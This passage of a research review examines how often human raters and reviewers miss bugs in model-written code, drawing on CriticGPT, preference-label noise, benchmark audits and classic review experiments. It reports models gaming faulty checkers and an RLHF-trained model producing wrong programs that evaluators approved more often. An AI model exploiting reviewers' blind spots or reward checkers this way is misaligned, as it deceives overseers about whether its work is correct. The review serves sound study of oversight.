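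Kabir and colleagues then recruited 12 people, 11 of them students, and gave them 20 minutes to judge answers to eight of the questions. ChatGPT had answered five of these incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in random order and in the same format. They could run code and search the web, but they couldn't look on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

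When ChatGPT's answer was wrong, the participants failed to notice 39% of the time. This figure is closer to a false approval rate than to a share of missed bugs. Seeing a human answer next to ChatGPT's probably helped, and four participants said they had compared the two to decide which made more sense. But four minutes is far less than the 50 that OpenAI's contractors took.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so choosing among them at random would have given a wrong answer about 63% of the time. Participants weren't generally misled, since on average they rated the human answers as clearly more correct. But there is no sign that they were more likely to prefer ChatGPT's answer when it was correct.

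When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, or solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between how well participants knew a topic and whether they overlooked wrong answers. With 12 people and five wrong answers, the study could easily have missed such a relationship. Participants had particular trouble when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation. This fits a finding cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* that people rely on an AI more when its output is harder to check.

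The study is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 made mistakes that few programmers would make, such as a loop condition that could never be true, and its error rate is a poor guide to current models. It is less clear how the 39% has changed, because better models make fewer errors but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

In an experiment on harder problems, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt programming-competition problems many times and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, and they could not run the code. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the problems got harder, and on some sets of problems they struggled to tell the two apart. ChatGPT wrote both programs, so the error in the failing one was natural, and the tests identified that program without a rater having to notice the error first.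 But a contractor who guessed would be right half the time, and the ban on running code removed the easiest way to check.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) provides more recent figures from a larger group, 86 Python programmers who judged assertions that language models had generated. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. For a function that removes duplicates from a list, a correct assertion would be that the new list is no longer than the old one. An assertion that the new list is shorter looks almost the same but would fail whenever the original list had no duplicates. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and reported similar confidence in both cases.

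The programmers approved about half of the incorrect assertions and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. If half the assertions were incorrect, 41% of the approved ones would be incorrect. The programmers' verdicts were only slightly better than guessing. These rates may not apply to whole programs, because an assertion is only about a line long and describes what code should do rather than doing it. Still, it is a little worrying that the programmers did this badly on assertions that short.

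Experienced developers who work on real projects are more selective. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI suggestions they got in the code editor Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all said they had to modify it. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the models' output. These figures suggest fairly strict review, but METR did not count the bugs left in the accepted code, so nobody can calculate a detection rate.

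## Errors found in preference data that raters had passed

The Human Detected Bugs set leaves out every answer whose errors the original rater missed. McAleese and colleagues looked for some of those errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless".

CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer in a large subset of this data. The researchers used a version whose complaints were more often right than ordinary ChatGPT's, but which left out more problems. If CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor decided that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially.

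For comparison, the researchers ran a replication without critiques. A second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first had called "flawless".

McAleese and colleagues report finding "hundreds" of errors, but not how many answers they ran the critic on or how many it flagged. If "hundreds" means at least 200 confirmed errors, contractors must have re-reviewed more than 800 flagged answers, since they confirmed errors in 24% of them.

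Most of the tasks did not involve code. CriticGPT was trained to criticise Python programs, so the researchers present the result as evidence that its skill carries over to other kinds of answer. Because they give no separate figure for code, neither percentage measures how often contractors approve buggy programs.

### What the two percentages leave open

The 24% is the share of flagged "flawless" answers in which contractors confirmed serious problems, not the share of all "flawless" answers. If the critic flagged 20% of the "flawless" answers, the confirmed problems affected 4.8% of them; if it flagged half, 12%. Nobody re-reviewed the unflagged answers in this part of the experiment, so any errors in those would add to these figures.

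Not all of the other 76% of flagged answers were cases of hallucination, because a critique could be right about a problem too small to change the rating much. The 24% also depends on which flagged answers people review. When the researchers prioritized tasks whose critiques their reward model scored highly, reviewers were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer hallucinations.

The comparison with 6% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether the second contractors rated the answers that the critic had flagged or "flawless" answers in general. If they rated the flagged answers, the whole gap comes from having the critique to read. If they rated "flawless" answers in general, some or all of the gap could come from the critic's choice of answers. Suppose the critic flagged 25% of the data, including every answer that an unaided second contractor would have marked down.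 Unaided contractors would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers (6 out of every 25), and reading the critiques would have added nothing. With a higher flag rate, selection alone can't explain the gap. At 50%, for example, it could raise the figure to at most 12%.

Even on that reading, the critic would have been useful, because contractors would find four times as many serious problems per review as they would by checking "flawless" answers at random. But re-rating every answer without the critic could still find more problems in total. At a flag rate of 20%, reviews with the critic's help would confirm problems in 4.8% of the data. Re-rating all of it unaided would find problems in 6%, but would take five times as many reviews.

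The 6% probably understates how many "flawless" answers were bad, because the first contractor had already removed the easy cases. In the earlier example, a rater catches 80% of 50 plain bugs and 20% of 50 subtle ones. A first rater would miss 10 plain bugs and 40 subtle ones, and a second would catch 8 of each, or 32% of what was left. If second contractors also caught 32% of the remaining bad answers, a rate of 6% would mean that about 19% of "flawless" answers were bad. Those detection rates are invented, and some of the 6% may be false alarms or differences in taste, which would lower the estimate.

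The 24% has a similar weakness. The critiques may have swayed the contractors, and OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. The contractors didn't accept everything, since they substantially lowered the rating of only about a quarter of the flagged answers. But McAleese and colleagues don't report an independent check of the problems that contractors confirmed.

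### Random and consistent errors in training data

As noted earlier, approved errors do the most harm to training when nearly all raters make the same ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), shows why in a formula. Suppose x is an answer and ρ(x) is the chance that its label is wrong. The loss that training tries to reduce is then, on average,

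(1 − ρ(x)) × (loss against the right label) + ρ(x) × (loss against the wrong label)

If labels are wrong at random, the error rate ρ(x) is the same for every answer, and as long as it is below one half, correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of answer. If raters consistently miss one kind of bug, ρ(x) can be close to 1 for code with that bug and close to 0 for everything else. The reward model then fits the data best by learning the wrong label for code with that bug, even if only a few percent of labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

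Random labeling errors weaken the measured preference for sound code. If careful raters would prefer a sound program to a flawed one 90% of the time, the sound program leads by 2.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. If 20% of the labels then flip at random, it wins only 74% of comparisons and its lead drops to about 1 point. Collecting more labels doesn't restore the original lead, but it makes the ranking more certain. The sound program would lose most of ten comparisons about 2% of the time, and most of a hundred almost never.

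Consistent mistakes can reverse the order, but they don't always. Suppose that q is the share of raters who notice a bug and that all of them choose the sound program. The rest choose the flawed program with probability t, because it is tidier. The sound program then wins a share of comparisons equal to

q + (1 − q)(1 − t)

| Share of raters who notice the bug | Others always pick the tidier program | Others pick it 70% of the time | Others choose at random |
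|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 58% | 70% |
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 60% |

Each entry is the percentage of comparisons the correct program won, and anything under 50% trains the reward model to prefer the buggy one. A low detection rate isn't enough to cause this on its own. If only one in five raters notices the bug and the rest choose at random, the correct program still wins most comparisons. For the buggy program to win more often, the raters who miss the bug must have a reason to favour it, such as neater formatting or clearer comments.

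In the cells below 50%, collecting more comparisons makes the sound program less likely to win a majority. With a 40% chance of winning each comparison, it wins the majority in about 17% of series of ten, but in only about 2% of series of a hundred.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same distinction for tired or distressed raters. If these states push judgements in no particular direction, their effects act like ordinary noise and fade as labels accumulate, but a persistent push in one direction remains even if the raters work independently. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so it isn't evidence that tired raters shift the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses a better-known case, in which raters favour answers that agree with the user. The reward model can learn to reward agreement even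 if the dataset covers both sides of every issue. If raters prefer tidy code, the reward model could learn to reward tidiness in the same way.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers have tested the distinction mostly on automatic checkers, which only mark answers right or wrong, because they can control exactly which errors a checker makes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to an initially perfect checker. With moderate random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate.

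The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models started their answers with it and mostly still reasoned correctly, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", a model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that this model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the correct checker. The checker had accepted few wrong answers at the start, so its initial error rate did not predict this failure.

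Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. In an experiment by Lv that they cite, a model trained with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without the errors. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical. Reward models trained on human preferences were outside the survey's main scope.

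Some results look less reassuring about noise in general. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30% and no safe threshold. Gupta and Joshi explain the conflict with more reassuring results by noting that these wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so they were not random and resembled answers the model was already likely to give. A contractor who approves a model's plausible error produces much the same kind of label.

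Consistent errors don't always cause harm, however. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines training tasks in which a model repairs software and tests decide whether it succeeded. The researchers confirmed 484 wrong repairs that the tests had accepted. They wrote extra tests that caught about a quarter of such errors, but training with the stricter tests made no detectable difference on new problems. One plausible reason is that the weak tests were scattered, so the model had no single trick to learn, as it would if a particular word always earned approval.

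The same study explains why a developer might not notice bad labels. The reward during training comes from the labels, so a model that satisfies faulty ones appears to be doing well. In the study, training on the set of tasks with the highest training reward gave no better results on new problems, on average, than training on the original set.

### How much preference data is wrong

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that searches for probable labelling errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all of which record human judgements. Many of the choices in SHP were probably matters of taste that the program couldn't predict. The 48% can hardly be an ordinary error rate, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

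*RLTHF* (2025) tested whether labels of this sort harm training. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's scores. The reversed labels made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, another human-labelled dataset. Models trained on the altered data did better than models trained on the original, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled.

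This method is best at finding isolated mistakes. When nearly all raters overlook a bug, the reward model's predictions match the wrong labels, so the labels appear correct. Finding the error requires information that the original raters didn't use, such as a test or a critique from a model with different weaknesses.

Several recent methods for cleaning preference data allow the chance of a mistake to vary from one answer to another. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example that raters are likely to agree and be right when one of two answers violates a clear instruction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also ties the chance of a reversed label to the content of the two answers. But allowing for such errors doesn't guarantee that a method can remove them. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found that when mistakes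 in simulated control tasks depended on features of the behaviour, a leading noise-resistant method usually did worse than one with no noise correction.

OpenAI's re-review of approved answers appears to have no public counterpart for code. McAleese and colleagues did not release their data, and audits from 2025 and 2026 examined material that people had not approved answer by answer. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a fault in the Skywork preference dataset. In about 30% of the data, mainly mathematics and code, the rejected answers consistently contained a stray formatting marker and the accepted ones did not. A reward model could get all of those comparisons right by detecting the marker, without learning anything about code.

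*X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 machine-generated programming tasks intended for training. The supposedly correct solution was wrong in 12.7% of them. Most of the faulty test labels in the sample expected empty output, a mechanical failure that the researchers could filter out automatically. These figures describe errors in synthetic data, so they don't measure how often human raters approve buggy code.

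### Faulty benchmark tasks that screening let through

Audits of coding benchmarks show how many flaws can get past screening more careful than a single contractor's rating. These audits found faulty tests and task descriptions rather than bugs in a model's answers, so their figures aren't miss rates for code review.

SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions. Three developers checked each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of these had flaws, partly because of the three independent checks.

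OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Like CriticGPT's 24%, this percentage applies to a selected group. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed ones among the 362 tasks that nobody audited.

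Many of the flaws are easy to understand once someone points them out. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests can run. In another, the tests cover three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the description mentions only one. A screener who reads the description alongside the original fix could easily miss either flaw, because the original fix passes and the flaw only becomes visible when someone tries a different correct solution.

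OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it was bound to find mainly tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept wrong work would be more common among the tasks that models pass. *UTBoost* (2025) looked for such tests by generating additional ones and repairing the program that reads the test results. It identified 169 wrong solutions that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct, and the corrections changed 11 of the 45 positions in the benchmark's ranking of coding systems.

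OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

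The best models had reached a pass rate of 80% on those 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 percentage points, so at least 10 must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass, which is the automated equivalent of a false approval. The engineers chose weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%.

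The engineers formed their own view of each task from the description, tests and original fix before looking at the automated analysis. The "flawless" re-review appears to have had a weaker safeguard against reviewers being swayed, so the engineers' higher count is more convincing. But they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit can't show how many of the other 445 are broken.

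## Whether model-written code is harder to check than human-written code

Most of the detection rates so far come from model-written code, so they don't show how much harder bugs are to catch because a model wrote the code. Reviewers also miss many bugs in human-written code, and experiments done decades before language models could program provide a baseline.

### What reviewers missed before language models

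Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, asked 59 experienced professionals to find the bugs in a small program. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, report that the participants were IBM developers and that the program, a text formatter, had 63 statements and 15 known bugs. Some participants tested the program using only its specification, others could also read the source code, and nine teams of three read the code and then met to pool their findings. The testers could continue until they believed they had found everything. On average, participants found only a third of the bugs, and no approach revealed significantly more than the others.

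Myers got the best results from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. If two people each find a third of the bugs independently, they will find 56% between them, though the gain is smaller when both tend to miss the same bugs.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) tested 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who averaged ten years' experience. The three programs ranged from 147 to 365 lines and contained 28 bugs, at least 19 of which the original programmers had made by accident. Each participant read one program without running it, tested another against its specification, and tested the third with inputs chosen to run every statement. On average, they spent just under three hours on each program and found 49.8% of its bugs.

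Judging from the differences Basili and Selby report, people found about 60% of the bugs by reading the code, compared with 50% by testing it against the specification and 39% by trying to run every statement. The readers had no comments in the code to help them.

People can run a program and still miss what it does wrong. When testers' own inputs made a bug visible in the output, the testers reported it only 70% of the time. Other bugs never became visible because nobody tried the right input. For example, the text formatter filled its empty input buffer with the letter "z", so it ignored any real line that began with "z". Like the "/safedir2" hole, this bug is easy to demonstrate only if you think of the right case.

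The professionals also estimated that they had found 75% of the bugs, when they had found only 50%. Their estimates were most accurate after they read code, and were unrelated to their results after they tested against the specification.

Security bugs are hard to find even when reviewers know there is one. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. One version had a textbook vulnerability: the program pasted a user's input directly into a database command. The other version didn't reject negative numbers when employees bought extra holidays, so they could receive money by entering one. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Sixty (41%) still didn't find it. The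 textbook vulnerability was much easier to detect than the missing check for negative numbers.

In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application for security, and none of them found all seven known vulnerabilities. More experienced developers weren't reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their results probably differed partly because some were more willing to report a suspicion.

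These results, along with the 50% that Tufano and colleagues measured, suggest that missing half the bugs is fairly normal when people review human-written code. A similar miss rate on model-written code would not be evidence that such code is harder to check. But subtracting this baseline from the contractors' miss rate in the OpenAI study wouldn't show how much harder model-written code is to check, because detection depends heavily on which bugs are chosen. Even among Basili and Selby's three programs, participants found a significantly larger share of the bugs in some than in others.

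### Tidy code and missing warning signs

The most natural reason to expect model-written code to be harder to check is probably that it may give reviewers fewer clues about where to look. A careless programmer often leaves inconsistent names, stale comments or clumsy logic. If a model writes every line equally neatly, whether or not the line is correct, those clues disappear.

The evidence that model-written code is neater is mixed. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compares Python solutions using SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The models' solutions had fewer bugs by this measure and would take less effort to fix overall, but on competition-level problems they sometimes had structural faults that the human solutions lacked. SonarQube doesn't check whether a program solves its intended problem,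 so code that looks cleaner could still be wrong.

Gao and colleagues report that AI-generated code is often hard to read and inconsistent, for example because it uses non-standard names or ignores a team's conventions. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites an analysis of code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, that found duplicated blocks, irrelevant helper functions and names that pointed to the wrong algorithm. A reviewer could use these flaws as clues, though newer models may leave fewer of them.

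It is also unclear how much neatness affects detection. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarises two eye-tracking studies. In one, people spent less time looking at code that followed a readability rule against deep nesting, but whether the code was logically correct made no difference to their total review time. In the other, people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. These findings suggest that people might look at tidy code too briefly to notice its bugs. But readable code takes less time to understand, so a shorter look may be enough.

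Neatness could even make bugs easier to catch. Khojah and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which only 15% of the changes made in code review fixed functional problems, while the rest dealt with things like structure and documentation. A reviewer who finds nothing untidy might spend more time on the logic, or might approve the code sooner. None of these studies measured which happens.

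Basili and Selby expected that helpful comments would have improved their readers' performance, and added that readers could ignore any comments they doubted. This is harder with a model's comments, which may describe what the code was supposed to do so fluently that a reviewer has no reason to doubt them.

### Different kinds of mistakes

Models make some mistakes that people rarely make. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* cites a study that identified ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from human bugs. But the earlier analysis of Codex found that Codex's code shared common mistakes with human-written code.

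Unfamiliar bugs aren't necessarily harder to find. For example, running the code is enough to expose a call to a function that doesn't exist. In the survey that Gao and colleagues describe, the bugs that respondents found hard to diagnose, such as missed edge cases, were also the ones that most resembled developers' own mistakes. If that is right, the hardest bugs for a reviewer are much the same whoever wrote the code, but the survey collected opinions rather than detection rates.

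A missed edge case is an error of omission, where the programmer left out something the program needed. Basili and Selby found that people who wrote tests to run every statement caught fewer such errors than people who read the code or tested against the specification. Of those who tried to run every statement, 44% found no errors of omission. Tests that run all the existing code can still fail to reveal that something is missing. A reviewer who judges a model's code by trying out what it contains has the same disadvantage.

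Model-written code could still have a different mix of bugs, which would change the share that reviewers catch. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught 80% of plain bugs and 20% of subtle ones found 50% of an even mix. If a model makes fewer plain mistakes than people do, so that three quarters of its bugs are subtle, the same reviewers would catch only 35%, even though no individual bug is harder to find. The model's code might still contain fewer bugs in total.

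Reviewers also disagree about which mistakes to look for in model-written code. Some of the practitioners Khojah and colleagues interviewed expected models to make more logical errors than people do, and checked the logic more closely. Others trusted the logic and looked for poor style or inconsistency. One test manager expected more logical errors from human programmers, while a developer thought models made a much broader range of mistakes, including some that would pass automated tests.

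### Having no author to question

A reviewer who doesn't understand a colleague's code can ask why they wrote it that way. A model can also explain its code when asked, but the explanation, like the code, may be plausible but wrong.

The author's absence can't explain much of the difference between laboratory results, because reviewers in the older experiments also worked without the author. Basili and Selby gave their code readers a specification and the source code, and those readers still found about 60% of the bugs. The author's absence matters more in ordinary software development, where reviewers normally work alongside the people whose code they read.

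Reviewers can also be too generous to human authors. A game developer told Khojah and colleagues that if a person had written strangely complex code, there was probably a reason for it, but the same complexity from an AI would immediately look odd. Some participants said they reviewed code from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly. Reviewers may therefore be more suspicious of model-written code, which could lead them to catch more bugs, raise more false alarms, or both.

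The prompt can partly replace the author as evidence of what the code should do. Fourteen of the 32 practitioners in the study used the prompts shown beside the code. Some treated a prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it, while others read it first as an explanation of the code. The first approach seems better for catching a misunderstood request, though it can't reveal a requirement that the prompt left out.

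Agent-written code gets independent review less often than human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had called on the AI agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the level for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026.

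Agarwal and colleagues warn that such comparisons depend on how an independent reviewer is defined. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who called on the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The figures also show only whether somebody reviewed the code, not how many bugs they found.

### How people read code labelled as a model's

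Khojah and colleagues studied whether reviewers behave differently when they believe a model wrote the code. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file.

People had written all of the code. The researchers adapted it from two open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to make sure no language model had contributed. They labelled some passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool, and added a date and a prompt. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so any difference in how they read it couldn't come from the code.

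An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, though the label made little difference for very short ones. It added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. The length of the jumps didn't change.

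The researchers take short jumps as a sign of careful, line-by-line reading, and conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length but has checked it more. The labelled code also came with a prompt and a coloured highlight that the unlabelled code lacked, so some of the extra attention may not have come from believing that a model wrote it.

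Khojah and colleagues inserted bugs into every file, but did not score whether participants found them, and told participants they wouldn't be assessed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time helped participants find bugs. It also can't show whether real model-written code is harder to check, because it didn't include any.

Eye-tracking studies have found that people read code differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Reviewers who thought a machine had generated a patch looked less at the code and more at its tests. Developers who knew they were repairing a model's code searched more and moved their eyes more often between the code and its comments. Looking at tests or comments only helps if they are correct.

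### Security bugs in AI-assisted work

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether AI assistance makes people's code less secure. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found little difference among 58 student programmers. The assisted group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the unassisted group.

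The two studies used quite different tasks. Perry and colleagues set several short problems in more than one programming language, each involving a known security risk, such as the "/safedir" question. Sandoval and colleagues had students write a shopping list in C as a linked list, a structure in which each item points to the next. The main risk in that task is mishandling memory, which students often do without a model. An assistant that is poor at checking file paths safely may still handle pointers no worse than a student does.

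Neither experiment measured how well people check a model's code. Whether an assistant appears to improve security depends on how often it suggests a flaw, how often the user catches it, and how often the user would have made a similar mistake alone. Suppose that 40% of an assistant's suggestions are insecure and users fix half of those, leaving 20% of the finished programs insecure. The assistant appears harmful if unassisted programmers write insecure code 10% of the time, neutral if they do so 20% of the time, and helpful at 30%, even though users catch half the flaws in all three cases.

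The 40% figure is plausible. Gao and colleagues cite a study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They also report that more recent work still found insecure code after Copilot gained a filter to block some of it. But these studies examined Copilot's output by itself, so they don't resolve the disagreement about what happens when people use it.

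The extra confidence that Perry and colleagues found is concerning because confident users are less likely to recheck the code. But the professionals in Basili and Selby's study overestimated their own detection rate by 25 percentage points without any AI, so overconfidence predates AI assistants, though they may add to it.

### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described here compared how many bugs the same people caught in human-written and model-written code with comparable bugs. The closest result comes from Trębacz and colleagues, whose automated reviewer had lower recall on code from OpenAI's coding agent than on human-written code.

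A good experiment would begin with programming tasks for which both a person and a model had written a correct solution. Researchers could insert the same bug into both versions and give each reviewer one version of each task. If reviewers found the bug less often in the model's version, its style would be a likely cause. Another set of tasks would use mistakes that the person and the model had made naturally, to see whether the kind of error also matters. Some programs would have no known bugs, so the researchers could count false alarms. Researchers would also label half of the programs from each source as model-written, to separate the effect of the code from the effect of reviewers' beliefs about who wrote it.

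Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the bugs in human-written code and 40% in model-written code. Even if every review were independent, researchers would need about 385 reviews of each kind of code, with one bug per review, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. OpenAI's contractors typically took 50 minutes per review, and at that pace the experiment would take roughly 640 hours of reviewing, before adding any bug-free programs or testing the labels.

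## How training on human approval makes wrong programs harder to spot

Training changes which mistakes a model makes, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them in a later version of the same model. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge programs that one model wrote before and after RLHF. They approved many more of the wrong programs written after RLHF.

### A reward that imitates a hurried reviewer

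The researchers used Deepseek-Coder-7B, a code model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They first trained it to imitate reference solutions to about 2,100 APPS problems, then applied reinforcement learning on a similar number.

RLHF normally requires a reward model trained on human ratings, but there weren't enough ratings of programs to train one. Instead, the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people judged programs and built an automatic substitute. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and used simple inputs, avoiding things like very large numbers. The substitute therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for that problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the untrained model passed.

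This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts (1 would be perfect agreement). Human verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the full test suite, so they matched the two easy tests better than they matched whether the program was correct.

For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues hired 20 evaluators and kept 10 after a practice round. They dropped people who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's, or who wrote tests in the wrong input format and then blamed the program. Most of the remaining 10 were students of computer science or electronic engineering, and all were experienced in Python. Evaluators had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers disabled copying to keep them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written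 a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

### What the evaluators approved

After the model was trained on human approval, the share of its programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. The evaluators' error rate increased from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Approvals and errors both rose by about 14 points. If correctness was unchanged, almost the whole net increase in approvals came from wrong programs, because each additional wrong program approved adds an error, while each additional correct one removes an error.

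The false approval rate rose from 29.6% before training to 47.9% after. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for problems that the model got wrong both times. This makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise the two versions could have failed on problems of different difficulty. But problems that a model fails twice are probably harder than average, so the rates may not apply to occasional mistakes on easy problems.

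The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. A lack of effort therefore doesn't explain why they approved more programs.

Evaluators were less than certain about many of the wrong programs they approved. Most of the increase in false approvals came from programs they called correct with 75% confidence rather than 100%. The pay scheme encouraged them to commit to an answer. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong, a verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program was correct could expect $5 by guessing with full confidence, so some false approvals were probably guesses. But the pay was the same for both versions of the model, so it can't explain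 the increase by itself.

### How the programs changed

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations and found that before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests.

The programs also became harder to read. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths a program can take. In one example, the original model put its faulty logic in a small function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the error, and they rejected the program. The trained model answered the same problem with nested loops and if-statements. Evaluators approved its program, which passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared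 with 58.3% for the original model's program.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one problem, cinema tickets cost 25 roubles, each customer in the queue has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program must decide whether the clerk can give every customer the right change. The original model's program compared each customer's note with the two before it, without checking that those two existed, and evaluators quickly spotted that line. Python may not stop with an error in this case, because a negative position counts back from the end of the list, but the program then looks at the wrong customer. The trained model's program checked the position before looking two places back. It was still wrong, but it passed all five of the evaluators' tests.

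The following program for the cinema problem is invented, but it shows how an error can survive tests like these:

```python
def can_serve_all(notes):
    n25 = n50 = 0
    for note in notes:
        if note == 25:
            n25 += 1
        elif note == 50 and n25 >= 1:
            n25 -= 1
            n50 += 1
        elif note == 100 and n25 >= 3:
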